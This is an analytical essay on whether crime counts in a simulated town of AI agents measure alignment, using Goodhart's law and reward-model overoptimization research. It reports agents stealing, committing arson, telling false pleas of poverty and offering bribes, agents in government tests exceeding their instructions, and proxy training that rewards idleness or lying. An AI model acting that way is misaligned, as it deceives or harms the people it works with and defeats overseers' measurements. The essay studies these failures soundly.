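Another problem is treating 683 crimes as strong evidence about a model. In Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Deepak Akkil describes a cascade in which an agent that gets a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and crime spreads the same way. If that is right, the 683 crimes are not independent decisions. One early punch might set off dozens more, and if it had missed, the town might have stayed calm for days. Statistically, a town is closer to one observation than to hundreds, and the published figures cover only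 one run of each town.

More runs would show how much luck matters. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town with only Grok agents and found wide variation between runs under identical rules. Anchor's role alone accounted for 90% of the crimes in one study and 86% in another. They used a different Grok model and runs of two or three days, so the percentages may not hold for the original Grok town. Still, the results make it harder to treat that town's 183 crimes as a general fact about Grok, since a different cast might have produced far fewer.

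The evidence that the models caused the gaps is therefore strong for the widest one, which Emergence AI says held up in repeated runs, and weak for the rest. Even the widest gap may not come from training alone, because each model ran on its vendor's default settings, including how random its choices were and how much text it could take in at once.

### From the town to the workplace

Even if Claude's good behaviour in the town did come from the model, Claude might behave differently when it runs a company's servers. Much of the coverage drew conclusions about real-world use directly from behaviour in the town. Fortune (2026) treated the results as a cautionary tale, and Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reported the makers' view that their simulation is the best way to learn how AI can behave in the real world.

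A deployed agent usually has a task and somebody who wants it done. Emergence World's residents had roles and a need to survive, but Akkil and colleagues say the environment as a whole had no goal. A model could be peaceful when little is at stake and still cut corners to meet a deadline.

The other difference is that crime in the town came with a label. A resident that wanted to steal had to pick a tool whose description called its use "a criminal act". At work there is rarely a separate command for doing wrong. An agent that sends customer records to the wrong company uses the same command it uses to send them to the right one, and it has to work out for itself that this time it shouldn't. Obeying a labelled ban is worth something, but it is an easier test than noticing an unlabelled one. (There is also the chance that a model in a town with a Victory Arch suspects that it is being tested.)

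Akkil and colleagues defend the simulation by arguing that most ordinary benchmarks last minutes or hours and test one agent at a time, whereas companies plan to run agents for weeks among other companies' agents. A small bias that does no harm in an hour could build up over two weeks, and a short test would miss it.

Adam Binksmith, who works outside the company, makes a similar case. He co-founded AI Digest, a British non-profit. It runs the AI Village, where 15 agents with their own computers have worked together for more than a year. He told Shaastra that people used to ask AI small questions and now hand over whole tasks, so the agents' long-term behaviour needs close study. He compares the village to an ecosystem that an anthropologist can visit, and doesn't present it as a controlled experiment. That modest description would suit Emergence World too, because watching agents for weeks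 is a good way to find out what might go wrong but a much less reliable way to estimate how often it will.

Recent incidents also make it harder to dismiss the simulated town as only a game. Scientific American describes tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute in which some agents went beyond their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. The tests show that an agent's actions under evaluation can have effects outside it, but not that an agent which punches its neighbours in the town is more likely to overstep its instructions in this way, which would have to be true for the crime count to measure alignment.

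Researchers who use AI agents to simulate human societies have been debating a related problem. *Position* (2026) argues that AI agents are not yet a panacea for social simulation, and calls for better reliability and clearer reasoning before anyone treats such simulations as scientific evidence or a basis for policy. Another paper, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, argues the claim in its title.

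Part of that criticism doesn't apply to Emergence World. When a simulation stands in for voters or shoppers, somebody has to show that the agents behave like those people. Emergence World's residents are the AI models being studied, so they don't stand in for anyone. But somebody still has to check the simulation against how the same models behave at work, since that is what it is supposed to tell us about.

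Akkil and colleagues warn other researchers that, until somebody has measured how far behaviour in short tests differs from behaviour over weeks, "isolated test results cannot be transferred to deployed agents with confidence". Two weeks of life in a simulated town is longer than an exam, but it is still a test, so its results need the same kind of check before they are applied to deployed agents.

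The check would be fairly simple to design. Researchers would run a dozen or more models through the town several times each, then use logs from real work to see how often the same models broke rules, for example by deleting files without permission or using passwords they had no right to use. If the models with high crime counts also broke more rules at work, the count would be useful for predicting behaviour, even if all the crime in the town was role-play.

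The published study has too few models to test whether the crime count tracks behaviour at work. Its four models can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of those either match a given ranking exactly or differ from it only by swapping two neighbours. A crime count unrelated to behaviour at work would therefore match the ranking by work behaviour that closely one time in six.

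## Three ways selection breaks a proxy: noise, extremes and false causes

Suppose somebody ran that check with a dozen models and found that those with low crime counts also broke fewer rules at work. A developer could then sensibly choose between versions of a model by their crime counts, which would put the count under optimisation pressure for the first time. The count might soon stop tracking good behaviour, which could happen in several different ways.

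*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways a proxy can fail into four variants. In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for the noise in the score. In *extremal* Goodhart, the relationship between the score and the goal is different at the highest scores. In *causal* Goodhart, somebody changes the score, or something that feeds into it, but this doesn't advance the goal because the score never caused it. *Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party who knows the measure and games it. The other three can mislead an honest developer working alone, even when the models have no information about the test.

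Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who can't see the goal and so keeps every option that scores above a threshold. A higher threshold means more optimisation pressure. Here the options are versions of a model. Since fewer crimes are better, a version's score is the negative of its crime count, and the best possible score is zero.

### The winner is partly lucky

Give a class of children a reading test. Each child's mark depends partly on how well she reads and partly on luck, such as whether the passages happened to suit her:

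score = goal + noise

Suppose a girl's reading score is her ability plus her luck, each measured as a distance from the class average. Suppose also that good readers are no luckier than bad ones, and that ability and luck have the same distribution, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. If she scores 3, ability and luck each contributed half of that on average, so her expected ability is 1.5.

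If the spreads differ, and both quantities follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, then each gets credit in proportion to its variance, which is the standard deviation squared:

expected goal = score × variance of goal ÷ (variance of goal + variance of noise)

This comes from the best straight-line prediction of the goal from the score, whose slope is the covariance of goal and score divided by the variance of the score. Because the score is the goal plus something unrelated to it, the covariance equals the variance of the goal, and the variance of the score is the sum of the two parts' variances. With ability as the goal and luck as the unrelated part, a score of 3 gives an expected ability of 2.7 if luck's standard deviation is a third of ability's, but only 0.3 if it is three times ability's.

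So a high score overstates the goal, and the gap grows in absolute terms as the score rises. But a higher score still means a higher expected goal, however strict the selection. Regressional Goodhart by itself reduces the benefit of selection but never makes the outcome worse. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the most fundamental of the effects because no inexact measure can avoid it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and suggests that this variant is the easiest to correct, by discounting the score as the formula does.

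It is debatable whether this counts as Goodhart's law, because the test was just as noisy before anybody selected on it. Selecting the top scorers only produces a group with more than its share of lucky children.

The effect is starkest when the versions being compared don't differ in quality. Suppose a developer builds 20 equally good versions of a model, tests each once and keeps the top scorer. On average, the winner's score will be about 1.9 standard deviations of noise above its true quality. With 50 versions the gap is about 2.2, and with 1,000 about 3.2. If the developer tested the winner again, its score would on average fall back to the level of the others.

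If the versions' true quality varies as much as the noise, selection is worth doing. The best-scoring of 20 versions then scores about 2.6 above the average version but is really about 1.3 better. The developer gets a better model but announces twice the real improvement.

Akkil and colleagues reported no spread between runs, so nobody can work out how much of the crime count in the original towns is noise. The best substitute comes from the all-Grok towns of Hyland-Wood and colleagues, where three short runs under identical rules ranged from no crimes to a few dozen. A developer who tested 20 identical copies of that model once each would probably find at least one with no recorded crimes. If the developer then released that copy as the safe one, users would get the same model as they would from any other copy.

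### When large errors are common

Normally distributed noise has a thin tail, which means very large errors hardly ever happen. Some quantities, such as wealth or the size of cities, have heavy tails, so values many times the average turn up regularly. If a score's errors are heavy-tailed, selection can go wrong in a way that discounting doesn't fix.

If quality runs from 0 to 1 and a developer sets the passing score at 10, only candidates with huge errors can pass. A perfect candidate needs an error of at least 9, and a worthless one needs at least 10. If the errors are normal with standard deviation 1, an error above 9 is more than ten thousand times as likely as one above 10, so almost no candidates pass, but nearly all that do are good. If the errors instead follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern in which doubling the size of an error divides its frequency by a fixed factor,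 the result is different. With a typical power law, the perfect candidate is only about 30% more likely to pass than the worthless one. If the passing score rises to 100, that advantage shrinks to about 3%, and the candidates that pass are little better than a random sample.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove results of this kind for several combinations of goal and error. With normal errors, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers fades, but so slowly that they consider selection essentially safe. With power-law errors and a bounded goal, moderate selection improves the goal, but stronger selection reverses the improvement until the top scorers are no better than the unselected average. The correlation among top scorers also turns negative. A worse candidate needs a larger error to reach the cutoff, and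 heavy-tailed errors that exceed a higher threshold also exceed it by more, so the worst candidates who pass tend to have the best scores.

For this case they give rules of thumb. If the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, a developer should keep at least the top half of candidates. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995, which no AI benchmark is likely to have with anything its users care about. But these limits depend heavily on the assumption that the goal is bounded. In another of their examples, the goal also had a heavy tail, though thinner than the error's, and the damage began only when they kept about one candidate in four million.

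In these models the top scorers may be worse than the moderately high scorers, but they don't fall below the average of all candidates. They can fall below it only if the errors depend on the goal, with bad candidates getting the largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which selection makes the goal worse without limit even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality.

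Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine this dependence. When goal and error are both normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising with selection even if the two are correlated, a case they call benign. When the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest for the worst candidates, selection drives the goal to its minimum. In their example, an error with a thinner tail brought the goal to its minimum faster, because a large error was then an even surer sign of a bad candidate. Judging a score therefore requires knowing which candidates get the large errors, as well as how thick the tail is.

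A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows what this might look like in an AI system. They drew 100,000 versions of a simple algorithm that recommends content to a user, and scored each by the satisfaction it was expected to bring. The scoring underestimated how far the user's tastes would drift towards what the algorithm had already shown them. Score and true satisfaction were still strongly correlated across all the versions, at 0.8. But the version with the best score, which was expected to bring a satisfaction of 61,099, brought only 986. The best version available would have brought 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say their toy example isn't compelling evidence about real systems, but it is a good reason not to take a correlation as proof that a score is safe to maximise.

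Crime counts probably have a heavy upper tail. If crime spreads in cascades, as Deepak Akkil describes, bad luck can add hundreds of crimes to a town's count, but good luck can't reduce it below zero. The tail is therefore a bigger problem for anyone trying to identify the most dangerous model than for a developer looking for the safest. One early fight may account for most of the crimes in the worst of 20 towns.

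### Too far up the scale

Running the test again removes luck, but it doesn't help if a very high score means something different from a fairly high one. Among children who finish between one and six books a month, those who finish more usually read better, but a child who finishes 60 is probably reading picture books.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways extremal Goodhart can happen. In the first, someone fits a simple rule to a limited range, as when a straight line matches the start of a curve but misses the rest. In the second, the rule is right for the range observed, but a different process takes over beyond it. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its top readings cover storms of very different force. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation (estimating within the range of the data) and extremal Goodhart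 to extrapolation (estimating beyond it). Extremal Goodhart is harder to predict because data from the ordinary range show no sign of it.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a model produces one of three answers. Two are ordinary, each with a 49% chance, and their true acceptability is 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a 2% chance and a true acceptability of 0.4, but it triggers a flaw in the scoring and gets the highest score. The score ranks the two ordinary answers correctly, so anyone who checked a handful of typical answers would conclude that the scoring worked.

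Now let the developer draw several answers and keep the one with the highest score. This method is called *best-of-n* sampling, where n is the number drawn. With the probabilities above, the results are:

| Answers drawn | Average acceptability of the one kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.47 |

When the developer selects from only a few draws, the result is mostly the better ordinary answer. As the number of draws grows, they become almost certain to include the rare bad answer, which is selected whenever it appears. By 20 draws, the developer would have done slightly better not to select at all.

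### Measuring the fall

The standard experiment on this is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a second AI model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and predicts which answer people would prefer. Its score is a proxy for what people want. Testing how far that score can be pushed takes a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They defined the gold model's score as the true quality and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

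Next they optimised a language model's answers against each small reward model while keeping track of the gold score. They used two methods: best-of-n sampling, and reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model towards answers that score well. To measure the amount of optimisation they used *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it compares the optimised answers with the original model's. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

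- Best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

In both formulas, α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly further optimisation reduces that improvement. The best-of-n curve is an upside-down parabola: true quality peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the decline after it is gentler. In both cases the small reward model's score kept rising past the peak, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen steady progress.

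The fit deserves some trust because Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 draws, then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Bigger reward models had a smaller β, so they could be optimised against further before quality fell. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. An optimised model five times the size started out better and gained less, but its quality surprisingly peaked at nearly the same distance.

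They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Suppose that longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data. The model learns to reward length, and optimisation then pushes answers far beyond the lengths in that data, to where extra length no longer helps. They argue partly by elimination, because under the noise formula above, true quality can only rise with the score, and in the experiment it fell. As they acknowledge, this rules out only well-behaved noise. The later results on heavy tails show that other kinds of noise can also cause a fall, so the shape of the curve doesn't show which explanation is right.

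The experiment also leaves out any gap between what people choose and what is good for them, because it used the gold model in place of people.

That result came from models of the GPT-3 generation, but later work has found the same pattern with newer models and other methods. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports it in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The decline with those methods can begin before training has gone through the data once.

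Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple rule for how the amount of data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) offer one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The largest true gain a developer could get grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that root, going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 would increase it by only about 40%.

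For the smallest reward model, though, a plain logarithm fits the data almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. Their theory explains this slow growth with the same mathematics as the 20 equal versions. Optimising against a reward model is much like using a noisy judge to pick the best of many random draws, and the best of a larger batch is only slightly better than the best of a smaller one. According to the theory, the distance a developer can safely let the model move from its starting point also grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the data.

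The rise and fall is common but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a proxy is wrong by the same amount for every answer, it still ranks the answers perfectly, and no amount of selection does harm. It cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues, who found four possible patterns: true quality may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The effect of optimising an imperfect proxy therefore depends on whether its errors favour the behaviour that optimisation will find.

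### Why the path turns

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the fall geometrically. A walker wants to get as far north as possible but follows a compass that points east-north-east. In an open field, every step still takes the walker some way north. But at a long wall running from north-west to south-east, the walker can get further in the compass direction only by following the wall south-east, so every step now leads further south.

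The compass direction is the proxy and north is the goal. Each point in the field is a possible way of behaving, defined by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The walls are the limits on these frequencies, such as the fact that an agent can't take an action less than 0% of the time. At first, training moves the agent straight towards a higher proxy score, which also furthers the goal as long as the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. Once the agent reaches a limit, it can raise the proxy score only by trading one behaviour for another, and the trade may hurt the goal.

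The fall comes late because the agent has to reach a wall first. Many walls deflect the path harmlessly, so the fall doesn't always come. A better proxy makes it less likely. If the compass pointed north-north-east, for example, the walker would slide north-west along the same wall and keep moving further north.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for the drop in 30,400 experiments in small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly chosen goals and proxies. True performance rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. That figure depends on the mix of worlds and proxies they chose, so we can't infer much from it about how often the drop happens when companies train language models. But the experiments do show that the drop can occur without a complicated or cunning model.

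### What a count of zero can still distinguish

The crime count also has a limit, since no town can have fewer than zero crimes. Like a wind gauge at the end of its scale, the count stops moving at zero while what it is meant to measure continues to vary.

A count of zero crimes in a full run of 150 agent-days makes a crime rate as high as the Gemini town's very unlikely, but not a lower one. A model whose agents commit one crime every 50 agent-days would average three crimes per run, and if the crimes were independent, it would still have a 5% chance of committing none. Crimes tend to come in bursts, which makes a run without any even more likely. A company with a thousand such agents could expect about 20 crimes a day.

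A count of zero therefore doesn't show whether a model never steals or steals only rarely. It is also weak evidence of what the model would do if provoked, as Kade's thefts in the mixed town showed.

A developer who selects versions by their crime count therefore can't use it to choose between versions that have reached zero. If five of 20 versions have no crimes, the count gives no reason to prefer any of the five, and a sixth version with no crimes would not be a sign of progress. To go further, the developer can run longer or harsher tests, or choose among the five by another measure.

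A more worrying possibility is that the meaning of the count changes before it reaches zero. A fall from 600 crimes to 100 almost has to involve less violence among agents who are still active, but a fall from two to zero needn't involve any change in how agents treat each other. The GPT-5-mini town had only two crimes, but its agents did too little to stay alive. The extremal question for Emergence World is whether low counts generally come from restraint or from something else, and five towns are too few to answer it.

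### Raising the score without touching the goal

Suppose that children from homes full of books tend to read well, mostly because parents who love reading both buy books and read to their children. The number of books at home is then a fair guide to how well a child reads. But a family that buys 500 books in bulk will raise that number without improving the child's reading, because the purchase doesn't change the parents' love of reading, which is the shared cause of both.

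Causal Goodhart, unlike the other two variants, requires someone to intervene. A school that only admits children from homes with many books is selecting, and may get good readers. If people misunderstand the causes but only select on the score, Manheim and Garrabrant classify the resulting problems as regressional or extremal. They describe three kinds of intervention, which act on a shared cause of the score and the goal, on a step between the goal and the score, or on the score itself, as when a teacher changes the grades. None of these requires uncertainty about the facts. The teacher, for example, knows that the new grades don't reflect what the students learned.

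Acting on a shared cause is the least obvious of these. If a teacher trains pupils in the general skill of taking tests, their marks may rise on two different tests. But the marks on the two tests were correlated partly because pupils differed in that skill. Once every pupil has it, a pupil's mark on one test is a poorer guide to their mark on the other, even though the pupils may be better off.

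For the crime count, the simplest hopeful picture has two chains:

- reluctance to harm others → fewer attempted crimes → fewer successful crimes → low crime count
- reluctance to harm others → good behaviour at work

If this picture is right, a low count is evidence of good behaviour at work because both come from the same disposition, but the count itself has no effect on that behaviour. A developer can improve both by making the model more reluctant to harm others, whereas changing a later step in the upper chain improves only the count.

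Removing the punching tool is the clearest case. Punches fall to zero in every town, whatever model runs it, but each model is as willing to punch as before, so we can learn nothing about the models from the number of punches. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues blocked all the criminal tools in some of their towns, no crimes occurred, but the agents kept trying to commit them. In one run that limited each type of crime instead of blocking it, agents used up their allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching.

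Rewriting the prompt can have a similar effect. Anchor's role accounted for most of the crime in those Grok towns, so a developer could probably cut the count sharply by giving Anchor a gentler job description, without changing the model.

Both changes can be reasonable. If the aim is to keep simulated buildings from burning down, removing the arson tool fully achieves it. But it would be a mistake to present the lower crime count as evidence that the model had become safer, and then give the model other tools.

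Similar things happen when AI models are trained. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Apologies presumably appeared in many of the answers people preferred, but adding one to a bad answer doesn't improve it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an automatic process that rewrote a model's instructions to make its explanations match the approved ones more closely. The match rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the model had picked up the right vocabulary, but it was no more precise at finding the defects it was supposed to explain.

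Real cases often involve more than one of these failures. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a model trained for legal reasoning against a proxy reward. By the end of training, its answers had more citations, more legal jargon and 86 more words on average. Its accuracy on 320 test questions had dropped by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right. Good legal writing typically contains citations and jargon, but they don't make an answer correct, so causal Goodhart explains why the answers could look better without being better. It doesn't explain why they got so much worse, since adding a citation shouldn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. Something in the training must also have lowered accuracy, which looks more like extremal Goodhart.

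Training a model to lower its crime count would be an intervention too, and we couldn't tell from the count alone where in the chain it had acted. The count would fall whether the training made the model more reluctant to harm others or only taught it to avoid three particular tools.

### Telling them apart

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together, and a single rising score is compatible with all of them. Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to look the same as regressional Goodhart in their experiments. To tell the variants apart, a developer needs a second observation and usually some direct measurement of the goal, even if that is too expensive to do often. In the table, a repeat means a test with fresh noise. For a town, that is another run. For a reward model, it means training another one on new comparisons, because a reward model's errors are fixed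 once it is trained.

| Variant | Sign | Observation that tells it from the others | Check on the crime count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The winner looks better than it is | The winner's score drops on a repeat, with nothing else changed | Run the winning version's town ten more times and see whether crimes reappear |
| Extremal | The goal levels off or falls while the score keeps rising | The high score survives repeats, and the score still tracks the goal among middling scorers but not among top ones | Compare crime counts with rule-breaking at work, separately for low-crime and high-crime models |
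| Causal | The score jumps after somebody changes something, and the goal doesn't move | The score still tracks the goal wherever nobody made the change | Count attempted crimes as well as successful ones, and test the same model with the old tools and prompt restored |

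## How a low crime count can reward the wrong behaviour

A developer who trains a model to lower its crime count presumably wants agents that are less willing to harm each other. But the training would reward anything that lowers the count, including idleness, and would give no weight to honesty, usefulness or anything else the count leaves out.

### Why omitted things suffer

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot instructed to increase only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point the robot can get more of one feature only by giving up some of another. Each feature also has a floor below which it can't fall. They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every feature missing from its instructions ends up at its floor. If an omitted feature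 were still above its floor, the robot could score higher by giving up a little more of it and using the freed resources to increase a feature in its instructions, so it wouldn't have finished optimising.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by requiring the squares of the four amounts to add up to no more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise the sum of those two. If the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and no feature can fall below zero, the numbers could go like this:

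| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first because the site has too little revenue and engagement. A designer would get the best result by stopping midway. After that, every gain in the score does more harm than good, and the last gain of about 0.14 eliminates all the remaining diversity and well-being.

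How bad the outcome gets depends on how low the features can fall. In this example the true value can't fall below 14.1, which is disappointing but not catastrophic. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result, in which the loss can be arbitrarily large, under two further assumptions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough to outweigh all the gains. Both results assume that the robot optimises as far as it can.

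*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies the same problem in employment. It starts from the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would make teachers neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test. Factory workers paid per item may likewise make more items of worse quality, or wear out the machines. Performance pay makes people work harder, but also directs their attention towards the tasks that earn it. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer should offer weaker rewards for a task when other tasks that compete for the worker's attention are hard to measure. Sometimes a fixed wage is best, even if the employer can measure part of the work well and objectively.

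How hard a developer should train on the crime count therefore depends on how well they can measure whatever the training might displace. The training may not displace anything, though. Both results are about things that compete with each other, and refraining from punching people doesn't obviously use up anything a useful, honest agent needs. In the Claude town, ten agents stayed alive and busy for 15 days without committing any crimes. It's still unclear which other kinds of behaviour also produce a low count, and how easily training would find them.

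### Doing nothing

Suppose the residents of a town have 100 dealings with each other a day, such as trades and joint projects, and one in 100 ends in a crime. Each dealing is worth 1 and each crime does 20 worth of harm. A developer could lower the count by making the residents less active or by making each dealing safer:

| Town | Dealings a day | Crimes a day | Value a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 1 | 80 |
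| Half as active | 50 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Ten times safer | 100 | 0.1 | 98 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The idle town has the lowest crime count, even though anybody would prefer the town that is ten times safer. Reducing activity lowers the count because every dealing carries some risk of crime. Optimizing for a low count therefore drives activity, which the count omits, to its minimum, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell predict.

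The GPT-5-mini town is the closest real case, with two crimes and no survivors. According to Akkil and colleagues, only 23.5% of its buildings had visits from at least three residents, against 88.2% in the Claude town. The residents published 12 posts and declared about one of the 90 possible relationships. The town shows that a model can already behave this way and get an almost perfect crime score, but it isn't an example of optimisation going wrong, because nobody had trained GPT-5-mini to lower its crime count.

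Dead agents are an extreme case of idle ones. If a town's ten residents all starved on the first day without committing a crime, it would have a lower crime count than a town where ten residents lived peacefully for two weeks apart from one theft.

### Lying instead of stealing

The crime count also leaves out harm that agents do by talking, such as lying. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. In the typical lie, an agent told one neighbour after another that it had no credits and would shut down, and asked each for one credit, while it still had credits to spend.

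Akkil and colleagues had their AI classifier look for lies even in private diary entries and plans, then checked each flag against the town's records. The most useful record was the credit ledger, which lists every transfer, theft and reward with its time. The software also reported agents' balances whenever they recharged or stole, and records of proposals and votes were available for checking claims about laws.

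| Town | Flags for deception | False pleas of poverty | Other confirmed lies | Declared experiments | False positives | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In declared experiments, some of the Claude agents agreed to spread claims they knew were false, to see whether their neighbours would believe them. They registered one such study in advance as EXP-011. The town had passed laws that rewarded attempts to test claims, and Akkil and colleagues leave open whether such a sanctioned experiment is a violation.

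In one of the other confirmed lies, Flora in the mixed town announced that a new article of the constitution was active when the residents had rejected it.

Many of the false positives were true statements. One Gemini agent complained that Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson. The records show that Anvil did both, but the classifier flagged the complaint as a fabrication. A developer who tried to reduce lying by training agents to trigger fewer of these flags would therefore be teaching them not to report crimes. The classifier also flagged open offers to pay for votes, which are a form of corruption but not lies.

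It is less certain that the Claude town was the most dishonest. The same false plea made to five neighbours counts as five lies, and Akkil and colleagues estimate that the Claude town's 29 flags came from only about six episodes. They don't give the number of episodes for the other towns. The Claude town also had more time to lie. Its 18 lies come to 0.12 per agent per day, while the Grok town's four lies in about four days come to 0.10, or more if we allow for the agents who died early. If seven of the mixed town's nine flags that nobody could check were real lies, that town would have had more lies than the Claude town.

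The classifier probably missed some lies as well. It read only the first 300 characters of each entry, and a few batches of 50 actions failed and were recorded as innocent. It was also a Gemini model, which may have made it more lenient towards the Gemini town. The audit still shows that residents of a town with no crimes told at least 18 lies. The classifier flagged nothing in the Claude town until the tenth day, so a week-long test would have found no crime or deception there.

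The lies were also fairly small. If every false plea had brought in one credit, the liars would have gained 18 credits, out of the roughly 120 that residents of the Claude town gave each other. A single theft can take ten. But an agent could easily mislead a colleague to get resources at work, where arson isn't possible.

Training on the crime count could make agents lie more. An agent that runs short of credits can earn them, ask for them honestly, lie or steal. If training penalises only stealing, the other options become relatively more attractive, and lying is often easier than earning. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe this kind of shift, but nobody has tested for it in Emergence World. A developer could do so by checking whether confirmed lies increase as thefts decrease.

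### Agreeing to everything

Training against crime might also produce agents that avoid disagreement, because a model that goes along with its neighbours gives them few reasons to hit it. This is the most speculative of the ways to reach a low count. The Claude town, where 98% of votes were in favour, is consistent with this idea, but the link between agreement and peace is weak in these five towns, since the violent Grok town also had high approval, according to the paper.

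Residents can harm each other by voting. If they vote to remove a neighbour, the neighbour dies and the crime count stays the same. On the first day, the Claude town approved Flora's proposal for an "inaction tax", which would take credits from agents who weren't doing enough. Taking ten credits from an agent this way would not count as a crime, even though stealing one would. All ten residents survived, and there is no sign that the tax hurt anyone. But in a town without courts, voting against a bad law is one of the few protections a resident has, and a developer who looked only at the crime count would have no reason to preserve that protection.

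### Trying and failing

The count includes only successful crimes. Suppose one model's agents attempt 40 crimes and succeed at 4, while another's attempt 10 and succeed at 9. The first model's count is less than half the second's, even though its agents attempted four times as many crimes.

Something like this may have happened in the GPT-5-mini town. The classifier flagged 23 of the agents' actions, but the town had only two successful crimes. All 23 flags must have been for violence, theft or destruction, because none was for deception or hoarding. Some of the other flags may be for threats or diary entries about earlier acts, so we can't tell how many were for failed attempts. But the crime count probably understates how often these agents tried to do harm.

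Corruption shows how large the gap between attempts and completed deals can be. In the Grok town, agents made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two bought votes, and no bribe went through. In one case the agents traded votes, and in the other the recipient returned the money, saying "the Signal is not for sale". An evaluator who counted only completed deals would conclude that these towns had hardly any corruption.

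Leaving out failed attempts also makes it harder to compare weaker models with stronger ones. A more capable model is better at finding its target and standing close enough to land a punch, so it will have a higher count than its predecessor even if both are equally willing to commit crimes. A developer who selected for low counts could end up preferring clumsier versions.

### Hitting back

The crime count gives a victim's retaliation the same weight as the attack that provoked it. Flora burned three buildings on the fourth day of the run and was burning 12 a day by the twelfth. Kade, the Claude agent in the mixed town, lost a home to arson twice and retaliated with two thefts. The arsons add two to the count, and so do the thefts.

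The count should include the thefts, because a company wouldn't want its agent to rob a supplier who had cheated it, however understandable the motive. But the count is flawed because it gives both agents the same penalty for very different conduct and doesn't record who started it.

In their blog post, Akkil and colleagues write that the agents running on Claude in the mixed town "committed crimes, although they did not in the Claude-only world". By the paper's definition, those crimes are Kade's two thefts. A developer who saw only the total would conclude that Claude behaves worse in a mixed town, and might train it to put up with anything.

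### Guessing, refusing and selling

All of these problems come from scoring one kind of outcome and leaving out another that matters. The same thing happens in AI evaluations that developers do use to compare models.

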